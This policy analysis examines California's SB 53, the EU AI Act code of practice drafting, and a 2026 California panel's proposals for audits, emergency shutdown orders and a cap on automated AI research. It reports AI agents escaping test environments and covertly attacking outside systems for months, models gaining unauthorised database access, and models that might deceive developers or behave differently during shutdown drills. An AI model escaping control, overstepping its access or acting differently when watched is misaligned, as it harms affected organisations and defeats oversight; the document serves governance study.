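*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), the enacted law, sorts companies into two tiers. A frontier developer has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 calculations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have to report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, but don't need a safety framework.

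The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
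- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

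Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. They apply to large developers that fail to publish or report what the law requires, make false statements, or break their own frameworks. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, though they must also report incidents.

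Unlike SB 1047, the law sets no penalty for the harm itself. A company's exposure depends largely on what it promised in its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little or write vaguely. The audits in the July version would have helped, because auditors would have had to identify any passages too unclear for them to judge compliance.

### What changed in September

Most of the cuts came in amendments dated 5 September, six days before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill. The committee said the amendments responded to opponents' concerns, and cautioned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The amendments cut the maximum penalty for repeated, knowing violations that endangered life from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the audits, even though Bennett, the committee's analyst, had written in July that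 the bill's goals would "necessarily require third-party verification".

One change strengthened the bill by giving some duties to companies with revenue of $100 million or less, which the July version had exempted however much computing they used. The exclusion for publicly available information narrowed the bill, but it followed the report's advice to focus on the risk that AI adds.

The new definition of a critical safety incident is harder to defend on the basis of the report. The July version covered any unauthorised access to a model's weights, and any loss of control that caused injury or property damage. The enacted version requires death or bodily injury in both cases. If an AI agent escapes a test and breaks into another company's computers but nobody is hurt, the developer may therefore not have to report it. The two main exceptions are harm on a catastrophic scale and a model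 deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

This is how the law came to have the gap that became obvious after the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. The July 2025 wording might have covered the attack because it included damage to intangible property, though lawyers could have argued over whether a break-in counts as damage. More than a year before the attack, the co-leads had recommended learning from near misses.

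Legislators also softened the bill's account of the evidence. In July, its opening findings stated that there was "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks if it is not developed carefully. The enacted findings state only that "there is concern" about this. The experts had written that the evidence was growing, so the legislature changed a factual judgement as well as the policy.

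### How much the report caused

Wiener said in July that SB 53 drew on the report's recommendations, and the committee described the bill as an attempt to implement them. The law's findings mention the working group and its report, and several repeat the report's principles almost word for word. The report clearly influenced the law's text, but its influence on the outcome is harder to show.

California might well have ended up with a similar bill without the working group, because much of the content predated the group's report. SB 1047 already included safety protocols, audits, whistleblower protections, CalCompute and the 10^26 compute threshold. Bennett notes that Anthropic had recently used the $100 million revenue threshold in its own transparency proposal. Major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. By July 2025, both houses of New York's legislature had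 passed the RAISE Act, which required safety protocols and incident reports.

The report's contribution is easiest to trace in the incident-reporting system, which combines mandatory and voluntary reports as the co-leads had proposed, and in the effort to keep thresholds adaptable. The report also helped get audits into the bill, since the committee cited it when adding them in July. The final law omits both the audits and the Attorney General's power to update definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the replacement for that power as recommendations from the Department of Technology to the legislature.

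The report may have mattered more as political cover. It gave Newsom a reason to sign a bill by the senator whose earlier bill he had vetoed, and the law refers to it as "the Governor's" report. Anthropic used it similarly in its letter of support, arguing that SB 53 put "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure rather than technical mandates. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

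SB 53 did not address the objections in Newsom's veto message very well. He had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, yet the new law kept the same compute threshold and reserved most duties for companies with high revenue. It also does not distinguish high-risk settings from ordinary ones, and its penalties are lower than SB 1047's, although he had called for severe consequences. The simplest explanation is that he could accept a law that required much less of developers, regardless of which models and companies it covered. He also seems to have thought the law was weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which was arguing against copying the law nationally, quotes him as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

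### The first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, before the state was fully ready. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system when lawyers began advising companies on the new duties, but it offered contact details for reports. That January, Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles and found only partial or vague alignment. The score partly reflects the choice of principles, which include data stewardship, a subject SB 53 was not designed to cover.

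Outsiders still cannot easily tell how well the reporting system works. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 1 January 2027. Large developers also send the state regular, confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Some of this secrecy has good security reasons, but it means most of the new evidence has gone to officials rather than to the researchers and voters who might have used it.

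The events of 2026 led even some regulated companies to ask for stricter rules. OpenAI called for an amendment that would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Newsom's September order asked for proposals to have independent organisations verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file under state law (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026).

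Earlier that month he had signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. They regulate who may carry out audits but do not require developers to be audited, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. More than a year after legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53, California still had no general requirement that frontier developers be audited.

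On 10 November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a study of the law's implementation by lead author Scott Singer, Ziosi and 11 others. *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma. On this view, the law lets companies design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, and uses their disclosures to inform later rules. But the study also finds that risks once thought hypothetical are now documented. Models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

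The study lists choices that will shape how the law works, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. It also calls for stronger outside evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement. It is meant to guide implementation, not to test independently whether SB 53 has made AI safer.

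Its authors also have a stake in the answer. One of them, former co-lead Cuéllar, now works at Anthropic, though according to the study he contributed while at Carnegie. Singer was a lead writer of the 2025 report. Another author, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The study discloses these jobs, but its judgement that SB 53 is a "critical first step" still deserves less weight because of them. Its call for better incident reporting and evaluation is more persuasive, because people who helped design the approach are conceding that the law needs strengthening.

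The study's claim that SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois also needs qualifying. New York's legislature had passed its bill before California's became law, and the working group had cited proposals from both states in its report. SB 53 may have influenced the final versions in both states, but the basic idea was already circulating. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks, and also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

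## How independent chairs wrote the EU code of practice with companies taking part

Unlike California, the European Union passed its law before the experts wrote their text. Its AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 with broadly worded duties for AI developers, and 13 outside experts then wrote detailed rules for meeting them. No parliament voted on the experts' text, but each company could choose whether to sign it.

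### What the Act requires and what a signature is worth

Article 53 of the Act covers all general-purpose models. Their providers, the companies that put them on the market, must document them and have a policy for respecting copyright. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which in practice means frontier models, mainly those above the Act's compute threshold.

Providers of these models have four extra duties. They must evaluate the model (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how low a risk has to be.

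Article 56 provides for a code of practice to fill that gap. The AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI, may invite every provider to help write it, whereas civil society groups and academics have only a supporting role. The article also let the Commission impose common rules if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. Providers therefore had a reason to help finish the code, because they would have had less say over the Commission's rules.

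The Act relies heavily on harmonised standards, which are operational rules agreed by European standards bodies, as CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. These standards take years to write, so the code serves in their place until they exist.

Signing the code makes a company's dealings with its regulator easier. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), officials will focus on whether a signatory follows the code. A company that doesn't sign must show in other ways that it complies with the Act, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

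Signing the code is a limited commitment, because a company can withdraw at any time, or leave out a whole chapter and lose only that chapter's benefits. The AI Office also promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every measure as acting in good faith. But signing does not give a company immunity, since the drafts stated that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

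### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The AI Office appointed the experts in September 2024 and divided them among four working groups.

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2. Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
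| 4. Governance | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

Most of the chairs and vice-chairs were academics or researchers. Schaake had been a member of the European Parliament, and Peukert is a professor of copyright law. The AI Office organised the meetings and gave legal advice, but the chairs and vice-chairs wrote the code. The division of labour was clearer than in the EU's earlier expert group on AI ethics, where company employees were among the authors.

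Counts of the other participants vary. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports more than 1,000 stakeholders, while a later Commission question-and-answer page reports over 1,400 participants, more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The higher number may include people who joined late or took part only once.

The schedule was tight. The experts published their first draft on 14 November 2024 and gave participants two weeks to comment. They then had three weeks to deal with 354 submissions before publishing the second draft on 19 December. Comments on the second draft were due by 15 January, so the consultation ran over Christmas. The third draft followed in March 2025, with comments due by the 30th. The final text came out on 10 July, ten weeks after the Act's deadline and about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

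Short deadlines favour organisations with full-time policy staff. They also hurt the text. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) warned that a passage might have stayed the same only because the experts had not got round to revising it.

After most sections of the same draft, the experts added a note on what they had changed since November and, in many cases, what kind of participant had asked for the change. Readers can use these notes, which California's process lacked, to follow some of the bargaining.

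### Which risks a company must assess

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six risks that every signatory with a frontier model would "treat" as systemic:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over autonomous models;
- the use of models to automate AI research and development;
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation;
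- large-scale illegal discrimination.

The experts also asked participants which risks to add, so at that point they seem to have expected the list to grow.

In December the experts split the risks into two sets. Signatories would commit to assessing the "selected" risks, but were only "invited to draw from" the second set. In their note, the experts wrote that they wanted a firm starting point and "significant flexibility" to add risks as these became better defined. The note does not name anyone who had asked for the split.

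The division mattered more in March, when the third draft put discrimination and privacy on the optional list. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objected that the Act's preamble gives harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as examples of systemic risk. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) attributes the change to a narrow reading of the Act, under which a risk is systemic only if the capabilities of the most advanced models cause it. Discrimination doesn't meet that definition because much weaker models can discriminate too.

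The Act gives the narrow reading some support because it defines systemic risk as specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The preamble supports the broader reading, and either would have been defensible. But the choice determines whether the strictest part of the code protects people from discrimination, so experts who interpret the definition are also settling a political question.

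According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), several members of the European Parliament urged Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, to reject the code "if necessary" should it fail to protect society from systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

The critics got part of what they wanted. The final text names four risks that signatories with frontier models must always assess: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Fundamental rights fall under a separate step, in which each company identifies other systemic risks its model might pose, so the company itself judges whether discrimination by its model is serious enough to count. Even so, CSIS found that the EU's rules cover more risks than any American state law on frontier models.

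The automation of AI research was also no longer listed separately. The record does not show who wanted it removed, and in 2024 it may have looked like the most speculative of the six items. By late 2026, Californian experts were proposing a legal cap on automating AI research.

### Whether outsiders must test the model

The rules on external evaluation changed after the first draft, under which signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by the AI Office or other suitable evaluators. They would also send their safety reports to the AI Office before making the decisions those reports concerned, and specify when a release would need permission from outsiders such as the AI Office.

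The experts' December note records that providers feared a "de facto pre-approval regime". They considered outside testing unnecessary and onerous in some cases, and pointed out that few qualified evaluators existed. Other participants insisted on mandatory testing before release. Nearly everyone wanted to know who would count as a qualified evaluator.

In the second draft, the experts made concessions to the companies on when outside assessment was required. A signatory would need an outside assessment of a given risk only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. If it searched in good faith and found no qualified evaluator, it could do the assessment internally and explain why. The experts also stressed that the results were due only at release and that companies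 could disagree with the evaluators.

Advocates of outside testing gained firmer conditions for the tests that did take place. Evaluators would need relevant expertise, adequate security and enough independence from the company. The company would have to give them sufficient access, time and resources and let them report their results independently, and it could not retaliate by cutting off access. After release, companies with closed models would have to offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to pursue outside researchers who tested the model in good faith and followed agreed rules. Few participants had objected to testing after release, probably because it could not delay a launch.

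The final code still requires outside evaluation of frontier models, again with two exceptions. According to CSIS, a company can skip it if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it cannot find adequate experts. Industry argued that even this requirement went beyond the AI Act, which lets companies choose between internal and external evaluation. Bengio replied that companies should not assess their own work.

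The second draft already contained both exceptions in substance, so the main concession came within five weeks of the first draft. The duty then stayed in the code through another seven months of lobbying, whereas SB 53's audit requirement was dropped. One likely reason for the difference is that the European companies took their complaints to experts who had to explain their changes in writing and could offer exceptions without needing a majority for the rest of the text.

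The duty's effectiveness depends on how companies use the exceptions. The "similar to a safe model" exception is easy to meet when each new model resembles the last one, and companies can keep citing the shortage of evaluators as an excuse. The shortage should ease as the profession grows, but at first each company decides for itself whether it has looked hard enough for an evaluator.

Two smaller changes also favoured companies. The first draft had required a company to send the AI Office the same safety report it used for its own decision. Some respondents argued that company lawyers would then insist on approving staff research into risks before it began. The experts dropped the requirement and asked only that the report include the reasoning behind the decision. The objection is plausible, but without the rule a company can send the regulator a different report from the one it uses itself.

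The second change was to near-miss reporting. The November text asked companies to set up processes for it, while the December text only encouraged them to. The experts described this as fixing an inconsistency in their first draft. SB 53 later had a similar gap.

### The dispute over access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence on politics, used interviews and lobby papers to investigate the drafting and published their findings on 30 April 2025. Euronews (2025) reported their conclusion that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules for advanced AI. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI as the companies the groups said had privileged access.

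Providers clearly had an advantage. The chairs held separate workshops for them and openly listed these among the features of the process, while most participants had surveys and large meetings. Article 56 had encouraged this by giving providers a stronger role than everyone else.

It made sense to talk to companies separately, because they know how they test their models and which measures would be unworkable, and some would not discuss security in front of competitors and a thousand observers. The same argument would apply to evaluators and security researchers, but they were usually in the larger meetings.

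Access also seems to have given companies influence, at least over external evaluation, where the experts recorded that they had changed the draft to address providers' concerns. But companies did not get everything they asked for, and the most contested duty stayed in. Meta attacked the second draft as "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, and the American government also opposed the code in a letter from its mission to the EU.

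On 30 June 2025, ten days before the code was published, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the final stage of the work. This could be more serious than the workshops, because late changes leave other participants no time to respond. The final text followed the third draft without a fourth round of public comment.

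The two campaign groups also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The groups said they had raised the matter with the Commission and received no answer (Table.Media, 2025, *GPAI Code of Conduct*). Whether or not this complaint is justified, the concern is fair, because a commission can vet its members carefully and still rely on unvetted staff.

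The European Commission defended the process as open, writing that the AI Office makes sure all participants have access to the information and "can contribute meaningfully". The chairs promised to make the work as transparent and accessible as possible, and noted that the AI Office had required them to have no financial interests. These statements show that many people could speak, but they don't rebut the charge that some got a better hearing.

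The experts' notes come closest to showing whose requests succeeded, but they refer only to "providers" or "some respondents" and never name a company. Campaigners had to use interviews and confidential papers to work out what each company had asked for. A public record of requests, sorted by company, would have taken the AI Office little effort and would have shown which requests succeeded.

Rights-holders such as authors, publishers and musicians had a different grievance. They wanted to control the use of their work in training, but the first draft offered them mostly soft commitments. Companies would take "reasonable measures" to keep pirated sites out of their data collection and were only encouraged to set up a contact point for complaints. A coalition of rights-holders' organisations objected that the final package failed to address their main concerns, despite their long participation.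 The drafters had less reason to satisfy rights-holders than companies, which could refuse to sign the code.

### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code an adequate way to show compliance. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

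Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta had made the same complaint about the second draft, so the later revisions had not satisfied it.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. It supported the safety chapter but called the copyright provisions an overreach and said that other parts of the code would harm innovation. Perhaps surprisingly, the safety rules were easier for xAI to accept than the copyright rules. This may be because much of the safety chapter resembles what the leading companies had already promised to do, while the copyright rules affect a cost that every developer already has.

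Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the list. The Act applies to them if they offer their models in the EU, whether or not they sign.

The total of 21 overstates support for the safety rules. Only a few companies make models advanced enough for the safety chapter to bind them, so signing it places little burden on the rest. Support among those few was still respectable, as most of the large American developers and Europe's best-known one accepted the whole code.

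### Enforcement, and what could replace the code

The Commission could not impose fines for the first year after the duties took effect. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, this is far more than the maximum penalty under SB 53. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

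The code also covers some incidents that SB 53 leaves out. According to CSIS, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. An attack like the one on Hugging Face seems to qualify, although lawyers could dispute whether the Act's duties apply to a model that a company is still testing internally.

The Commission published draft rules for its own investigations in March 2026. The rules would let the Commission inspect a model's weights and hosting infrastructure, use every level of access that the provider's employees have, and require the provider to turn off logging that might reveal how officials test the model. They would also allow interim measures against a model that poses a serious risk. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, welcomed these powers in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and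 Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026).

Its main criticism concerned the outside experts who would carry out the evaluations. The draft considers their formal ties to a company over the previous 12 months, but research funding, free computing time and seats on advisory boards can fall outside that test. The European Medicines Agency considers industry employment over the previous three years. Uuk accepted that equally strict rules would exclude too many people in such a small field, and proposed phasing them in after August 2028. He also wanted evaluators barred from taking jobs with providers for 12 months afterwards, and public summaries of the findings, which the draft does not require.

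The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, who must declare their interests. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a formal alert without waiting for a government to ask its opinion, and the Commission can then evaluate the model. This power is modest, but the code's chairs had none once they had handed over their text.

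The Commission has meanwhile also begun asking experts how Europe could build frontier models or secure access to them. Its Expert Forum on Frontier AI first met in April 2026, and a report on the views of more than 100 experts followed on 15 July. In the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026), the experts call computing infrastructure and energy the most urgent priorities and warn that the next one to two years could be decisive. They also want more legal certainty about using copyrighted and personal data in training.

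The forum's members came from AI developers, other industry, investors, research, think tanks and governments. The published description mentions no rights-holders, consumer groups or civil rights groups, although the forum discussed an issue on which they had fought the code. The forum does not write rules, and its report is not official policy. But an office that both enforces safety duties and helps build a domestic industry has goals that may conflict, and this forum strengthens the industry goal.

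Companies are also trying to shape what comes after the code. In the weeks after the hacking incidents of summer 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for industry-led safety standards, developed alongside government oversight (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). They said industry practice changes quickly and that common standards could prevent a "race to the bottom".

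They have a point about speed, since the AI Office only has to review the code every two years. But standards bodies are friendlier to industry than the working groups were. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) found that the European bodies writing AI standards were heavily skewed towards technology companies. If harmonised standards replace the code, the process will lose its independent chairs and the notes that let outsiders see some of the bargaining.

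### How much a signature proves

The Act's duties bind everyone, so a company that doesn't sign the code must still meet them, but in a less predictable way and with more questions from officials. A signature shows that a company prefers the code to that alternative. A company could dislike the code and still sign, as Google did while warning publicly that the Act and the code might slow the development of AI in Europe.

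Refusals to sign are more informative than signatures because they brought closer scrutiny. Meta accepted that scrutiny to stay out of the code, and xAI did the same for two chapters. Their decisions show that signing was a real choice, which makes the other signatures somewhat more meaningful. They also show where resistance was strongest, which a parliamentary vote or polite objections in a consultation might not have done.

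The harder problem is that the drafters needed companies to sign. A code that no large company signed would have looked like a failure, however good its content, so the need for the companies' consent shaped the text before anyone counted signatures. Sensible rules would probably attract many signatories, but so would rules with generous exceptions. The number of signatories therefore doesn't show which kind of rules the code contains, or whether it is acceptable to people who could not sign, such as rights-holders or users of the models.

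How companies act under pressure would be better evidence. Every major signatory was still on the list a month after fines became possible, which is mildly encouraging. Stronger evidence would be companies bringing in outside evaluators when they could have claimed an exception, or delaying a release because of what the evaluators found.

The next revision will be a harder test, because an update does not automatically bind existing signatories. The AI Office has to invite them to sign again. If the events of 2026 lead it to remove the exceptions to external evaluation, or to restore automated AI research to the list of risks, companies can compare the two versions and decline to sign the stricter one.

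## How California's 2026 panel proposed shutdown powers, audits and a compute cap

California took up AI safety again after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026 and attacked other organisations' systems. Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September and named his four outside advisers five days later. On 18 November he released the resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in Washington.

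### What the order asked and who answered

California's order listed four possible amendments, three of which relied on independent verification organisations. These organisations would work inside the laboratories and audit them periodically. They would check companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments against standards the organisations themselves considered adequate. They would also keep testing each developer's kill switch. The fourth amendment would widen the definition of incidents that companies must report.

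The report proposes moving one of these powers to the state, which would set the baseline standards, according to the Governor of California's release. A private organisation would no longer choose the standard it applies. That is a sensible correction, because an organisation that depends on companies for its fees has a reason to choose an easy standard. The report also proposes letting the state order a shutdown. Neither this power nor the cap on automated AI research was on the order's list.

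The Government Operations Agency, which prepared the report, will also run the application process for verification organisations. The Office of Emergency Services, which the agency consulted, would investigate after every shutdown order. The plan gives new powers to the departments that shaped it. Departments often draft rules they will later administer, and they know what their staff can manage. But this overlap makes the outside experts more important as a check. Without published dissents, legislators will have to ask the experts to find out whether they support a particular proposal.

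### The two laws behind the plan

Newsom had signed two laws on auditors the week before his order. SB 813, by Senator McNerney, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess whether AI systems are safe and recommend ways to reduce the risks they find. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, creates a public register of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

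The executive order was meant to speed up both laws (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). The order apparently gives the agency until 1 December 2027 to start work on the register.

The report's proposals would make audits compulsory, which neither law does, but the requirement could not take effect immediately. Even if the legislature adopted it in January 2027, no verification organisation could apply for approval until the agency had published its criteria, which are due by 1 May.

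### Standards, evaluators and incident reports

Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own safety framework. The report would have the state add minimum standards for safety, security and transparency, set with reference to national and international ones. Wiblin notes that the report approvingly cites Guidelight AI Standards, a group that has drafted possible rules of this kind. Accounts differ on who would have to meet the minimum standards. The governor's release refers to "all AI companies", while Wiblin describes a duty on large frontier developers only.

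The verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This would leave them a good deal of discretion. If a standard barred models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, the organisations would still have to choose the questions, decide how hard to try to defeat a model's safeguards, and set the score that counts as a failure.

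The auditors would have full access to the people and information they need throughout training, development and deployment, and would give the state their unredacted findings. METR, the auditing nonprofit, had extensive access to Anthropic for a recent study, but sceptics complained that the published results lacked rigour, partly because Anthropic had removed so much data. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, describes the dispute. The Californian plan would solve this problem for officials, though not necessarily for the public.

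The burden of proof would fall on the developer. If a company could not show that it met the standards, a court could bar it from developing its models further until it did. This could matter more than any single standard, because tests of frontier models often give inconclusive results. Such results would count against the company, whereas under an ordinary penalty clause they work in its favor.

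The state would license the verification organisations and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. The report also suggests that officials consider assigning evaluators to companies. Assigned evaluators would have no client to lose, so this would address commercial pressure more directly than revoking licences, which the state can do only after someone notices a problem.

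The funding plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster, would work slightly against this. CalMatters reports that the money would come from a surcharge on the fees companies pay to auditors, which would give companies another reason to press for short, cheap audits.

The panel's proposal would require companies to report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one, which would close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. Most incident reports would be due within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

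The shorter deadline will not help with incidents that nobody notices, because under SB 53 the reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident. Newsom's order stated that some agents had been hacking other companies "undetected for months". A 48-hour rule would also need to require developers to monitor their models, since otherwise companies that looked less carefully would have fewer incidents to report.

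Two days is also too short for a full investigation, so early reports will contain mistakes. Officials would need to accept corrections without treating each one as a false statement. The report would also restore the whistleblower protection for contractors that legislators cut from SB 53, and extend it to former employees.

### The emergency shutdown order

Each company would need a tested plan for shutting down its own models, and an independent evaluator would check it. The tests would have to include attempts to make the shutdown fail. The shutdown requirement resembles the one in SB 1047.

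The state's own power to order a shutdown is new. Officials could use it if the company had not acted and they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The order would take effect at once. The developer could then challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it during the case.

Officials would also have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. If an agent were attacking outside systems, for example, cutting off its internet access might be enough, and hospitals or banks could keep using the same model for other work. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance.

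California can already act after an incident. The week the report came out, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had tested models without adequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. But a lawsuit takes months or years, so it is of little use while an agent is still running.

The shutdown comes before the hearing, which favours the state. This is defensible because a mistaken order would interrupt service for some days, and a judge could shorten that, whereas a late order might come after irreversible damage. But the argument depends on officials using the power rarely. A few days' interruption is expensive for a company with millions of users, and repeated false alarms would make companies and judges less willing to believe the next one.

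### Which questions experts can answer

In 1972 the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg introduced the term "trans-science" for questions that people can ask of science but science cannot answer. One of his examples was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers could calculate a very small probability, but to check it directly they would have to run about 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. He also included questions that depend on values, such as which fields of research deserve public money. Weinberg thought that scientists in disputes over such questions had a duty to make clear where the science ended.

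Newsom's questions about feasibility and efficacy were mostly scientific, but the panel answered with recommendations, and nobody can recommend a law on feasibility alone. The table separates the scientific part of each proposal from the rest.

| Proposal | What experts can largely settle | What they cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| State baseline standards | Which tests reveal a dangerous capability, and how often they miss one | How much risk a company may impose on other people |
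| Licensed evaluators | What skills and access a useful evaluation needs | Who assigns and pays them, and how much commercial secrecy to give up |
| 48-hour incident reports | How quickly a developer can detect and describe an incident | Which near misses are worth the cost of reporting, and who may read the reports |
| Emergency shutdown | Whether the mechanism works in drills, and which services depend on the model | How strong the evidence must be, and which official decides |
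| Quarterly compute reports | How to measure computing power and trace it to particular work | How much of a company's plans the state should see |
| Cap on automated AI research | Roughly how automation affects the speed of development | What percentage to allow, and how much delay to accept |

The shutdown power involves both of Weinberg's difficulties. One is that nobody can test in advance how likely a switch is to work when it is most needed, although this is a factual question. Engineers can run a drill on today's model, but not on a future model that may recognise drills and behave differently in them. The other difficulty is deciding how strong the evidence must be before an official interrupts a service. That depends on whether people mind a false alarm more than a missed one, so better experiments would not settle it.

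The division is not perfect, because technical work also involves value judgements. An evaluator who sets the pass mark for a safety test is, in effect, deciding how many dangerous models to let through to avoid blocking harmless ones. Legislators can't set every pass mark, but they can require evaluators to publish and explain their choices, because the public may otherwise mistake a judgement about acceptable risk for a measurement.

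### The compute cap

Researchers worry about recursive self-improvement because AI systems that do most of the work of building their successors might speed up progress beyond what people can supervise. Under the panel's proposal, companies would report each quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. If the state judged the risk had become unacceptable, it could cap that share.

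The reporting duty looks feasible, at least for a developer that cooperates. A company can meter its own chips and usually knows which job ran on each one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic published its own figures and plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measures.

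The share still depends on which uses of computing power are counted. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power, and an AI agent uses 1 unit to design an experiment that takes 9 units to run. The share is 1 percent if the company counts only the agent, or 10 percent if it also counts the experiment. If a statute did not specify which figure to use, each company could choose, and most would presumably choose the lower one.

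A cap on the share of computing power that agents use for research also does not limit the total they use. If agents use 20 of a company's 100 units and the company doubles its computing power, they can use 40 units while their share stays at 20 percent. Since frontier developers are expanding quickly, a company could obey a fixed cap while automated research grew every quarter. A limit on the absolute amount would avoid this, but it would go out of date as chips and software became more efficient.

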